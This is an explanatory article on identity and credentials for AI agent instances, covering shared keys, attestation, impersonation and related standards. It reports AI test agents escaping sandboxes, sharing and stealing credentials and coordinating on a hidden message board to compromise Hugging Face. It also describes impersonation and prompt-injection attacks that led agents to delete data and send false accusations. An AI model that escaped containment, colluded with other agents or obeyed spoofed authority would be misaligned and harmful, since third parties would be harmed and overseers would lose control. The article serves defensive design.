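# Credentials for AI agent instances: asserted, attested and runtime-witnessed identity, and what each should permit

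## What an agent instance is and what a credential can show

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as editing files, running programs, sending messages and calling services that other companies run. The model only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software called the harness launches the model, passes it text and executes its tool calls, which are written requests to run a program or contact a service. The model and harness can both be copied, so an operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) can start as many copies as its computers will hold. Each running copy is an agent instance, with its own process, task and context (the text the model is currently working from). The instances that one operator runs make up a fleet.

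Credentials help a service decide whether to act on an agent's request. A credential is data that the agent presents to support a claim about its identity or authority. The issuer creates and signs the credential, and the service that receives it is called the relying party.

Suppose a company runs 50 copies of one coding agent, all started from the same software. Most of them are fixing bugs or writing tests. A package registry, a public server from which developers' machines download ready-made code, receives a request to publish a new version of one of the company's packages. A field in the request reads "instance 17". Publishing is among the more consequential things a coding agent can do, since other people's computers will download and run whatever the registry accepts. But the field is only text, and anyone who can send the registry a request can fill it in the same way.

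### Five things a credential may identify

Ask who sent that request and there are at least five correct answers, most of which fit all 50 instances equally well.

| What the credential identifies | What might identify it | Which of the 50 share it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A version name, or a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its weights | All 50, and the model's users everywhere else |
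| The software build | A hash of the harness, the standing instructions and the tool settings | All 50 |
| The running instance | A short-lived key or certificate for one process | Instance 17 alone |
| The operator | The company's account at the registry | All 50 |
| The principal | A signed grant from the person or organisation for whom the agent acts | Those that work for the same person or team |

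In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish similar levels and warn that merging them leads to the wrong remedy. Their example at the top level is a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. It gives no cryptographic guarantee that the running model is the one described. The operator and the principal can be the same party, but here the company operates the fleet, and the principal behind a particular release might be the developer who maintains the package.

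The instance is the hardest of the five to define, because the word has two common meanings. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a context window plus the user who began it, which is roughly one chat session. Under this definition, having the model regenerate an answer creates a new instance. Engineers who run cloud systems usually mean a process on a machine. One process can serve several conversations at once, in which case a certificate for the process covers all of them. The company in the example gives each task its own process, so "instance 17" refers to one process, one context and one task together. Even so, Otsuka and colleagues caution that such a certificate authenticates the container but does not show what the process inside it will do next.

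### Tokens, keys and signatures

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation settles what that party may do. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), South (2025) points out that when an agent acts for a person, the service has to authenticate both the agent software and the person, and capture the person's intent to hand over particular permissions. Even if both authentications succeed, the service may still refuse the request, for instance because the agent is trying to publish a package that the person never had the right to publish.

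The simplest credential is a bearer token, a secret string that works for whoever holds it. Ganesan (2026) writes in *Agent Authenticator*, a design for agent credentials that is not yet fully built, that coding agents mostly inherit the tokens already in a developer's environment. Such a token may be stored in a plain configuration file and permit publication to a registry from any machine. The token shows only that the sender has it. One of Ganesan's cases is the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026, which stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to put copies of itself into the packages those developers maintained.

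With a key pair, the holder never has to send the secret. The holder generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key to keep and a public key that anyone may have, and uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A credential can then be a document in which an issuer's signature ties a public key to a name. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) lists the minimum contents as a public key, an identifier, the issuer's signature, and details such as the dates of validity and the principal. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards.

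Possession of that document proves little, since the agent shows it to every service it contacts. The presenter must also demonstrate that it holds the matching private key, typically by signing a fresh random number from the relying party, or the request itself. This is proof of possession. An eavesdropper who records the exchange gets a signature over a number that the relying party will not accept twice. A standard called DPoP extends the idea to tokens: it binds a token to a key that the client holds, so that a thief who has only the token can do nothing with it. (A thief who can also read the file where the private key lies is back in business, which is why so many designs go to trouble over where the key lives.)

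The proof also has to reach the component that decides what to permit. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes an easy mistake in which a framework copies the caller's name into a message header. The next component reads the header and ignores the identity that the encrypted connection has already proved, so the agent is choosing its own principal.

A credential also needs an expiry date, after which relying parties refuse it, and a means of revocation, so that the issuer can withdraw it earlier. Sharif requires that an issuer be able to revoke one agent's identity without disturbing the principal's session or the principal's other agents, which rules out lending the agent the user's own token. He also requires that a relying party be able to check a credential offline, without contacting the issuer each time. These requirements conflict, because a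 relying party that checks offline may accept a credential the issuer withdrew an hour ago. Short lifetimes limit how long a withdrawn credential can still be accepted. Sharif's sample credential lasts three months. Credentials in the *Five Primitives* design last minutes, and the issuer revokes one by declining to renew it.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) states that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced this exact payload, but not that the claims in it are true or that the signer left nothing out. If the harness signs "instance 17 ran the full test suite", the signature shows that the harness made the claim, but not that the full suite ran.

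### Why agents strain existing identity systems

Software has long had credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human identity. But agents fit existing credential systems badly, partly because they are easy to copy. An agent's model weights, harness and standing instructions are all files, and two processes with the same files and the same key look identical from outside. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware. This is slightly too strong for a company that gives each process its own key and keeps count, but it holds against an attacker who can copy the key along with everything else.

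A person registers for an account once and keeps it for years, whereas an agent instance may start, finish its task and shut down in seconds, before any administrator could have approved it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public whether an agent's identity should last only for a task or stay fixed, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

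Agents also take instructions from the text they read. A conventional program receives a button click or a completed form, which South describes as a clear and auditable grant of intent, but an agent may have to work out what someone wants from a forwarded email thread. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in material the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Ganesan notes that for a coding agent this material includes bug reports, documentation and the source code of other people's packages. If instance 17 reads a bug report containing a hidden order to add a malicious file and publish, and obeys it, the instance is a hijacked authorised agent that still has a genuine key, a valid signature and an account in good standing.

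An agent's behaviour is an unreliable way to identify it. Otsuka and colleagues find "no stable behavioral anchor", because the same input can produce different outputs and a change of configuration alters behaviour between enrolment and action. In a fleet, fifty copies of one agent also work in much the same way, so even a perfectly steady style would identify the build they share but not the individual copy.

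People disagree about how much of this is new. Some of the people drafting the IETF's guidance on agents argue, in IDPro's *Assembly Required*, that an agent is a workload, the industry's word for a running piece of software, and that the standards it needs already exist and only need to be combined. Otsuka and colleagues hold that the gaps are structural and that engineering effort alone will not close them. The disagreement is narrower than this suggests, because Otsuka and colleagues also rate workload identity, the family of systems that issue short-lived credentials to running processes, as available and mature. They find that accountability is missing when agents delegate to other agents, as is any check on an agent's intent. So cloud engineers seem to know already how to handle copied and short-lived instances, at least inside one company's systems. Injected instructions remain a problem,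 because certificates can't show what instance 17 had been reading.

### From "IDs for AI Systems" to the current drafts

Chan and colleagues made an early case for identifying individual AI instances. Instances of the same system can behave differently because of their users' instructions, a malfunction or a hijacking, and an investigator needs to tell them apart. They found existing identifiers too coarse for this. Service tokens identify a user or a device, user accounts separate one user's activity from another's, and a system card describes every instance of a system alike. They modelled their proposed ID on an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance record. An ID for an AI system would likewise contain an identifier for one instance, plus attributes such as the system's documentation, safety certifications or earlier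 incidents.

They also named three attacks that an ID must withstand. Someone may alter it in transit (tampering), forge one in the issuer's name (ID spoofing), or attach a genuine ID to a different instance (instance spoofing). Encrypted connections protect against tampering, and signatures protect against ID spoofing. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent in a fleet because the ID itself is authentic. They recommended only limited experiments, chiefly where agents make financial transactions or contact real people, with services still open to instances without an ID.

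Standards bodies have since taken up the subject, mostly for business software. South's white paper appeared in October 2025 and the NIST concept paper in February 2026. Galluzzo (2026), a co-author of the concept paper, said in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still lists the project description as forthcoming. At the IETF, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposed applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. The working group on workload identity adopted their draft, and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own document, known as AIMS.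 *Workload Authorization Grant*, a draft by Carleton (2026), an employee of the AI company Anthropic, narrows AIMS to platforms that host many agent instances for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never reassigns, so "17" in last month's logs cannot refer to a different agent from today's "17".

These IETF texts are all drafts. For the NIST project, Booth and colleagues list software development and deployment among their possible use cases, but they limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise and set aside external agents from untrusted sources. That scope leaves out the example, because every company's agent is external to a public package registry.

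### Three strengths of proof

An asserted identity is supported only by what the agent or its operator says. Signing the statements with a key the agent generated itself does not change this, because the signatures show only that the same key-holder made each statement.

Attested identity relies on signed evidence from another component about the instance or its environment, gathered when the issuer creates or renews the credential. For example, the cloud platform that started a process might sign a statement of which build it started and where. Until the next renewal, the relying party depends on that evidence still being accurate.

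Runtime-witnessed identity depends on an independent component that observes the instance while it runs and ties particular actions to it. In *HANSARD*, a proposed architecture for investigating agents (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), such witnesses record every model call and tool call that passes through them and sign with keys the agents cannot access. *AIREP* (2026) cautions that a separate key does not by itself make a witness independent, because one party can control several keys.

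Usage in the literature is looser than this. Sharif, for one, calls any signed claim an attestation, including an agent's claim about itself.

For the request from instance 17, the registry would want answers to these questions:

- Did the request come from the company's fleet, or from somebody who has got hold of its token?
- Did it come from the process that the company calls 17, and not from one of the other 49 or from a fifty-first copy on a stranger's machine?
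- Is that process running the build that the company believes it is running?
- Has someone with rights over this package authorised this instance to publish it, and does the permission still stand?
- Is the file in the request the one that instance 17 produced for that task, and did the decision to publish come from its principal or from a line in a bug report?

For many packages, the first and fourth may be enough for a registry, since its contract is with the company and it can treat which of 50 identical copies did the work as an internal matter. The registry needs to recognise individual instances when the company has given them different permissions, so that a request from instance 23, which was supposed to be writing tests, should fail. It also needs to do so when one instance goes wrong. If it can recognise instance 17, it can refuse that instance's key and leave the other 49 at work,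 rather than having to block all 50 to stop one.

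## Impersonation and shared credentials in a fleet

The registry publishes a release requested by "instance 17", and the release contains malware. The company finds that its process 17 spent the whole afternoon writing tests. "Impersonation" is a loose term for this that covers several different failures, and fixing one of them can make another easier to cause.

### Four separate problems

An outsider may have posed as the agent. Someone who stole the company's publishing token, as the Shai-Hulud worm stole tokens from many developers, can publish from a machine unknown to the company.

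Another agent in the fleet may have posed as instance 17. Instance 23, which isn't supposed to publish anything, could write "17" in the field or read 17's key from a disk the two processes share. This can happen without malice. An agent can confuse two names, or somebody can give it the wrong one (models have accepted false names in experiments), and an agent in the middle of a delegation chain can misreport whom it is acting for.

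If all 50 instances share one credential, the registry can't identify which instance sent a given request, even though every request is genuine and no instance has impersonated another.

Two instances with separate keys may still not provide two independent reviews. Suppose the registry accepts a release only after two reviewers approve it, and the company assigns instances 18 and 19 to review it. Each signs an approval with its own key. But they are copies of one agent, with the same model and instructions, so the second approval may only repeat the first.

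These failures damage different properties. Attribution is the ability to tell who did something. Selective revocation is the ability to stop one instance while the others carry on. Least privilege means each instance has only the permissions its task requires, and fair counting means each independent party counts once.

| Problem | What it defeats | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider poses as an agent | Attribution: the record points to the company | Selective revocation, if the stolen credential belonged to one instance |
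| One agent poses as another | Attribution, and least privilege if the two have different permissions. Revocation may hit the wrong instance | The registry still knows which company to call |
| Many instances use one credential | Attribution, selective revocation and least privilege | Outsiders without the credential stay out |
| Copies of one agent appear as independent participants | Fair counting | Everything else: each copy can have a valid key and a clean log |

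In the last two rows, fixing one problem can create the other. A shared credential gives many instances a single identity. A company that fixes this by issuing 50 keys, one per instance, also makes it possible for one agent to vote 50 times, because each copy counts as a separate voter even though the copies don't judge independently.

### What a shared key costs

Suppose the company has one registry key and puts a copy in each of the 50 processes. When a bad release appears, the registry's log shows that the key was valid but not which instance used it. Revoking the key stops all 50 instances, including the 49 that weren't involved, so whoever is on call has to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to halt the whole fleet. The key must also carry every permission that any instance needs, so if one instance publishes packages, all 50 are able to.

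The shared key is also likelier to leak, because a thief only has to find the worst-kept copy. Take an invented leak rate: each copy leaks with probability 0.1% a month, independently of the others. The key stays secret only if all 50 copies do, so it leaks with probability

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

in any given month, and the thief then has the authority of all 50 agents. The expected exposure is 50 × 0.049, or about 2.4 agents' authority a month. With 50 separate keys it is 50 × 0.001, or 0.05, which is about 49 times smaller.

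With separate keys, the chance that at least one of 50 leaks is still 4.9%, but the thief usually gets one agent's authority instead of 50 agents'. The difference in expected exposure widens as the fleet grows, because exposure from a shared key rises roughly with the square of the number of agents when leak rates are small. With 500 agents at the same invented rate, a shared key has a 39% chance of leaking each month, and the expected exposure is 197 agents' authority, compared with 0.5 for separate keys.

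This result depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that keys leak independently. Ganesan describes the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, in which malicious versions of a package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. That is an average of more than two per machine, as you would expect if an attacker who gets into a machine takes whatever credentials are there. Suppose the company's 50 separate keys are all in one folder and leak together or not at all, again with probability 0.1%. The expected exposure is then 0.05 whether the folder holds 50 keys or one. To get the 49-fold improvement, the company has to store the keys apart as well as issue them separately.

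The other assumption is that each additional key adds to what a thief can do. If each of the 50 keys can publish any of the company's packages, a thief with one key can do nearly everything that a thief with 50 can. Separate keys reduce the exposure only if they also have narrower permissions. Ganesan also describes a case of overly broad permissions in which no key was stolen. A malicious bug report in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents, which was possible because a single token covered every repository the user could reach.

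Separate keys improve attribution and selective revocation even if both assumptions fail. If fifty keys sit in one folder with identical permissions, the log can still distinguish process 17 from process 23, provided that each process uses its own key. In Ganesan's design, each agent has a different key for each service, and the service stores that key as a credential, which it can revoke without affecting the human's account.

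### How common static and shared credentials are

The best-known count is of static credentials, which are secrets that stay valid until somebody changes them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is the program at the tool's end of the connection. In that analysis, 88% of the servers needed credentials, and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue tokens with limited permissions and an expiry date.

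A static key isn't necessarily shared, since the company could give each of its 50 instances its own. The figures also describe published code, which may differ from what operators run. They do show that the tools agents connect to often require the kind of secret that is easiest to copy to all 50 instances.

The usual figure is that 46% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues give it as 45.6%, and report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Both numbers come from a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents and could benefit from finding that sharing is common. Respondents who report "shared API keys" might also mean one key for a whole fleet or one for each small team, and the arithmetic above gives very different results for each. I think the survey is decent evidence that sharing is common, but a poor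 estimate of how common it is.

Leaked credentials are easier to count than shared ones. Ganesan reports that a 2026 survey of public GitHub found 28.65 million secrets newly leaked in 2025. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 were valid. These counts don't give a leak rate per key because nobody knows how many keys exist, so the 0.1% above is still an invented figure.

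### Sharing on purpose: Claude Tag

Some operators deliberately have agent instances share an identity. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, puts the Claude agent into the channels of Slack, a workplace chat service. In the earlier version, each user linked a personal account. Now an administrator gives Claude its own account in every system the channel's work involves. Each conversation thread runs in its own sandbox, an isolated working environment, so it is close to a separate instance, but all the threads in a channel normally act through the same accounts. Each private channel has its own identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one.

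Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two main reasons for the change to a shared identity. Agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager steer the same thread, no single person's permissions are the right ones. A shared identity also stops people from using the channel to reach someone's private documents. Personal connections are an exception. According to Anthropic, Claude can use a personal connection for its owner's task in a channel if the owner allows it, and that part of the work runs with the owner's permissions and under the owner's name.

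In this arrangement, unlike the one with 50 copied keys, the sandbox never receives the key. When Claude sends a request to, say, a data warehouse, the request passes through a proxy at the edge of the sandbox. The proxy checks the request against the administrator's rules, fetches the credential from a separate store and attaches it. Adding sessions therefore doesn't add places the key can leak from. If the store leaked at the invented rate of 0.1% a month, the expected exposure would be 0.05 agents' authority, the same as with 50 separate keys. A hijacked session can't steal the key, but it can still send any request the rules allow, and the proxy will attach the credential.

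Attribution suffers more because, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, customers' systems see only requests authenticated with the credentials the proxy attached. The warehouse's log therefore shows the service account and doesn't distinguish between two threads in the channel. Customers can recover some of this information from other records. Code changes that Claude proposes link back to the Slack thread they came from, and scheduled jobs show who created them. Enterprise customers can also read session transcripts, including tool calls, once they have enabled the interface for this. But Anthropic says that there is no per-action log of every task and who asked for it, and that its export of network events can miss requests. To find out who prompted a query, an administrator may have to compare the warehouse's log with the transcripts or the Slack thread.

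Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, writes that Anthropic's own log ties each task to a requester, which is more than Anthropic claims. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents, and his article appeared on the Cloud Security Alliance's site.

His main criticism is better founded. Everyone in a channel gets the same capability from Claude, so a product manager without permission to roll back a software deployment can ask Claude to do it. Borah calls this "authorization laundering". Security engineers have long called it the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its greater authority on behalf of the person asking. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member without access to a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel's profile grants Claude that access. Tenable, a security company, quotes Anthropic's warning that anyone who joins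 a public channel gets whatever access an administrator has attached to it. Administrators can set a channel's permissions to suit its least-privileged member. Anthropic has also announced a check that would require the requesting user to have permission, but Borah noted in August 2026 that it had not shipped.

Revoking an identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was used. Anthropic counts this as an advantage, and it is one when the whole identity is in doubt. But when only one thread in a public channel has gone wrong, revocation would cut off every public channel in the workspace. The customer's administrator can instead turn Claude Tag off in a single channel, while the warehouse can only refuse the account.

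Sharing one identity among several sessions seems reasonable to me when the sessions do the same kind of work for the same group of people, the sessions can't access the key, and the operator can itself trace and stop a single session. A channel of engineers who can all read the same repositories fits that description. Sharing an identity is harder to defend when one member of the channel is allowed to do things that another isn't, or when someone outside the company needs to know which session acted.

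### Credentials passed among agents: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI shared credentials they were not meant to have. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in sandboxes meant to isolate agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked from data OpenAI supplied and relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they list among the investigation's limitations.

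OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same credential for an internal server, from which agents fetched software packages. Agents also used the credential to leave notes for one another on the server, which they could do without exploiting a security flaw. In late June, some of them used it to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but two days later agents had found another way to post on the server. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board.

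A credential shared by so many workloads can't be used to tell which of them took a particular action. To find out who had written a message, Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for the action that produced it. This worked well enough in a random sample of 100 messages for them to conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The operator had given them the transcripts, whereas Hugging Face, examining the same events from outside, had no comparable records.

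On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, all valid and able to make changes, but Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Any agent that read the board could then act as those users. Agents later posted credentials from Hugging Face's own production systems as well. An agent running GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's publicly released models, took one of these from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

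An outsider was posing as a legitimate user, and many instances were sharing the stolen identity. Each problem made the other worse. Hugging Face could not tell from a valid token whether its owner or an agent was using it, or, once the tokens reached the board, which agent. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, partly because its staff found stolen credentials in the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

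Giving every OpenAI agent its own credential would not have prevented this, because the agents were using other people's. Proof of possession would have made the exposed tokens useless to agents that had only read them on the board. It would have helped less later, because the agents also obtained signing keys and could use them to make new credentials that the servers accepted.

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent after confusing two names, and had triggered a response it didn't want. Another agent considered in its reasoning whether someone might be spoofing names deliberately. Agents then began to sign messages. An agent would post a public key next to its chosen name so that others could check its later messages against that key. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that posted keys and 429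 signed messages by the end of that day, out of about 63,000 messages on the board.

The agents had generated the keys themselves and nobody had vouched for the first post, so the signatures could not show that a key-holder was the agent everybody had known by that name the day before. A signature also protects only a reader who checks it, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking.

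### One agent counted as many

When other agents began to post on the message board, the agent that had founded it reasoned that they had all discovered messaging simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues explain that the founder had in fact inspired them. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face were instances of a single model, and some agents on the board had exactly the same task. Much of the work on the board over the following days rested on the belief that an automated scorer would read the agents' transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was using no such scorer. Hundreds of agents acted on that belief, but their number was not evidence that it was true.

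In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain weight in a system that counts identities. This is easy with a fleet of agents. A person who wants to rate a package 50 times has to open 50 accounts and behave plausibly in each, whereas a fleet operator can start 50 processes, give each a key, and have each write a review in its own words.

Reputation can be faked in the same way. Fifty copies can do small jobs for one another and leave good ratings. The operator can restart a copy with a bad record under a new key, or let one instance build up a good record and then copy its credential to the other 49, which inherit a history they had no part in.

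Copies are also a problem when everyone is honest, because extra reviewers help less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a malicious change 10% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while three that always fail together would miss it 10% of the time. Copies of one agent probably fall in between, since the same model can give different answers to the same input. A second copy may catch a slip the first made by chance, but it is much less likely to catch something the model reliably overlooks.

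Stronger credentials solve only part of this problem. In Ganesan's design, each signature includes a counter that must always increase. Suppose someone clones instance 17, along with its key, when the counter is at 40. Both copies will sign their next request with 41. The registry accepts the first request to arrive and revokes the key when the second arrives with the same number. The repeated number doesn't show which copy was the original, and the cloning goes undetected until both copies have made a request. The counter also doesn't detect 50 copies that each have their own key, because each copy's counter increases correctly.

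Otsuka and colleagues address copying by binding each instance to hardware. This makes extra identities more expensive, because each needs a chip or a share of one. The expense may deter a prankster, but it does little against an operator that already rents machines by the thousand. Hardware binding also does not make two copies on separate chips think any differently.

Where the number of ratings or approvals matters, a registry could allow one rating per operator instead of one per instance, or require the two approvals to come from different organisations. These rules are crude, since two quite different agents at one company would share a single vote, and a determined operator can register a second company. Two unrelated companies may well build their reviewers on the same model, too. Each approval would then have a different owner to hold responsible, but both reviewers might overlook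 the same malicious line.

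## Asserted identity: the agent says who it is

In the Hugging Face incident, agents could post to the message board under any name, and the registry's "instance 17" field likewise holds whatever name the sender chooses.

An asserted identity rests only on the word of the agent or its operator, so the relying party would receive the same information if both were lying. Each claim has to be tested separately against this standard, because the relying party may have proof of which company sent a request but only the company's word for which instance sent it.

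| What arrives | What the relying party can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A name in a prompt | Nothing | Who wrote the sentence, and with what authority |
| A display name on a chat platform | The account's permanent ID | That the name is really the account holder's |
| A self-description file | Which web domain served it | The name, logo and abilities listed in it |
| A signature from a self-generated key | That the same key made earlier signatures | Who holds the key, and how many copies exist |
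| A request signed with an operator's key | Which operator's key signed it | Which instance sent it |

### Names in text

A language model receives an instruction and a claim about who gave it in the same stream of text. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of test attacks on teams of agents, exploits this in its impersonation tests, which add a phrase such as "As requested by the admin" to a request that the agents should refuse. The researchers wrote ten of these requests for each of five fields (education, law, finance, healthcare and news) and gave them to teams of four agents, running each team on ten models in turn.

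Averaged over the ten models, the attacks succeeded 78% of the time when a lead agent assigned the work, 80% when the agents took turns in a fixed order, and 82% when each agent chose who went next. The lowest success rate was 40%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in the fixed-order teams.

The phrase may explain only part of the result. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the result to agents giving priority to apparent authority, but the benchmark doesn't include the same 50 requests without the phrase. They also report that agents often carried out openly malicious requests. One agent flagged an order to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious, then deleted them. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and current models may refuse more often.

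A chat platform gives the relying party better evidence to check than text. Discord, for example, lets users change their display names but gives each account a permanent user ID. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) connected agents to Discord, gave them email and command-line access, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris. A researcher who wasn't the owner kept asking Ash for private information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

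The researcher then opened a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there, and accepted the name. It began to comply with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrator access. One of the researchers later used the same trick to tell Ash about an invented emergency involving a named man. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and within minutes other participants were asking what was going on.

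Discord gave the impostor's account the same user ID in both channels, so the ID that exposed the fraud in the first channel was still there in the second, but nothing required Ash to check it. We can't estimate from one success how often the trick would work, and Shapira and colleagues say that several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. They suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every new channel.

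### Files in which an agent describes itself

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent find and call another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an Agent Card as a file describing an agent server's identity, capabilities, skills, service address and authentication requirements. The operator publishes the file at a standard location on its website, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* explains. A client that fetches the card over an encrypted connection can tell which domain served it. If the card contains the description "release agent, reviews every package for malware", the client knows only that somebody in control of the domain wrote it, not whether it is true.

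The operator can also sign the card. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer first puts the file into a canonical form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of entries, so that two copies with the same content produce the same hash. The signature comes with the name of the signing key and an address where the verifier can fetch the matching public key. The *card signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, notes that a signature stays with the card when a client stores it or receives it through a directory, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only on its way from the server.

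A valid signature may still come from the wrong signer. An attacker can write a card in the company's name, sign it with a new key and give the address of a key set on the attacker's own server, and the signature will verify. The client therefore needs to know beforehand whose keys it accepts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* makes this point by separating the mathematics of a signature from the policy for trusting it. It adds that the specification makes signing optional, and says that clients should verify a signature when there is one.

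The card also describes only the agent that receives a call. The caller has to prove its identity separately, and the reference page *A2A Protocol* quotes a rule that servers must authenticate every incoming request using credentials sent with it. If instance 17 calls another agent, its own card does not authenticate that call, even if the card is properly signed.

Agents that connect to tools through MCP can describe themselves in a Client ID Metadata Document. The document was designed for OAuth, in which a program (the client) gets its token from an authorisation server, which normally has to register the client first. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), an IETF draft, instead uses a web address as the client's ID. The server fetches the file at that address and checks that the ID in the file matches the address character for character. This shows that whoever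 controls the address published the file for that client.

The rest of the file is less reliable. Parecki and Smith describe the client's name, logo and links as "asserted by the client", and warn that a malicious client can use the name or logo of a better-known one. They therefore want the server to show the user the domain name as well. A server can also take its own precautions, such as showing an extra warning to the first 100 people who approve a new client, or to anyone approving a client whose domain is only days old. The client is identified only by its domain, so if the company lets the domain expire, the next owner can become the client.

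Fetching the file also doesn't prove that the program making the request belongs to the domain. The program can prove this if its file contains a public key and it signs with the matching private key. If the file lists no method of authentication, the server has to assume there is none, and any program can give the same address as its ID. The server will still send the result of the user's approval only to a return address listed in the file. This safeguard works well when the return address is on the company's website. It is weaker for a coding agent on a laptop, where the return address may be on the laptop itself and another program could be listening there.

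All 50 of the company's coding agents would normally use the same ID, because the file describes a client rather than an individual running copy of it.

### Keys that an agent makes for itself

Suppose an unknown agent posts its own public key on Monday with the message "I am the company's instance 17", then posts another message on Tuesday signed with the private key, as some agents did on the message board. An impostor who copies the name can't sign later messages with the same key without stealing it, so this is considerably better than a display name.

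The signatures prove continuity, but nobody has vouched for Monday's message, so the agent's link to the company is still only asserted. Security engineers call this trust on first use because it depends on the first contact having been honest.

Continued possession of the key isn't quite the same as continuity of the agent. If instance 17 saves its key to disk and shuts down, the next process can load the file and keep signing with it.

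Some systems use a hash of the public key as the agent's name. This prevents two agents from claiming the same name with different keys, which would have settled some of the confusion on the message board in July. The hash doesn't show which company is behind the name.

Continuity is enough for some purposes. A public bug tracker could let whoever opened a report edit it later, checking only that the edit is signed with the same key as the report. Connecting the key to anything else, such as a company, requires someone other than the key holder. The company could log in to its registry account and register instance 17's public key, and the registry could then link signatures made with that key to the company. If a cloud platform checked the process before certifying the key, the identity would be attested.

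### Requests signed with an operator's key

Websites have long relied on programs to identify themselves with a User-Agent string, a line of text that any program can copy. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to replace this with something verifiable. The group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* announcement, says a bot may want to authenticate as belonging to a company or developer, or as part of a product, but does not list individual instances.

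The group's current draft is the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), which it adopted on 1 September according to the document history on the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page. The procedure has three steps:

1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory at a standard address on its domain.
2. The agent's software signs parts of each web request with a private key, and adds a header called Signature-Agent that tells the website where to find the directory.
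3. The website fetches the directory and checks the signature against the key listed there.

A successful check shows that the sender had a private key matching a public key that the domain's owner has published, so the website has cryptographic evidence for the claim about the operator.

The signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. TinyFish's *web bot auth signs the sender* explains that the client chooses these parts and lists them in another header. If the signature covered the registry's address and the time but not the uploaded package, a compromised proxy between the agent and the registry could replace the package and the signature would remain valid. A registry should therefore require the signature to cover a hash of the package.

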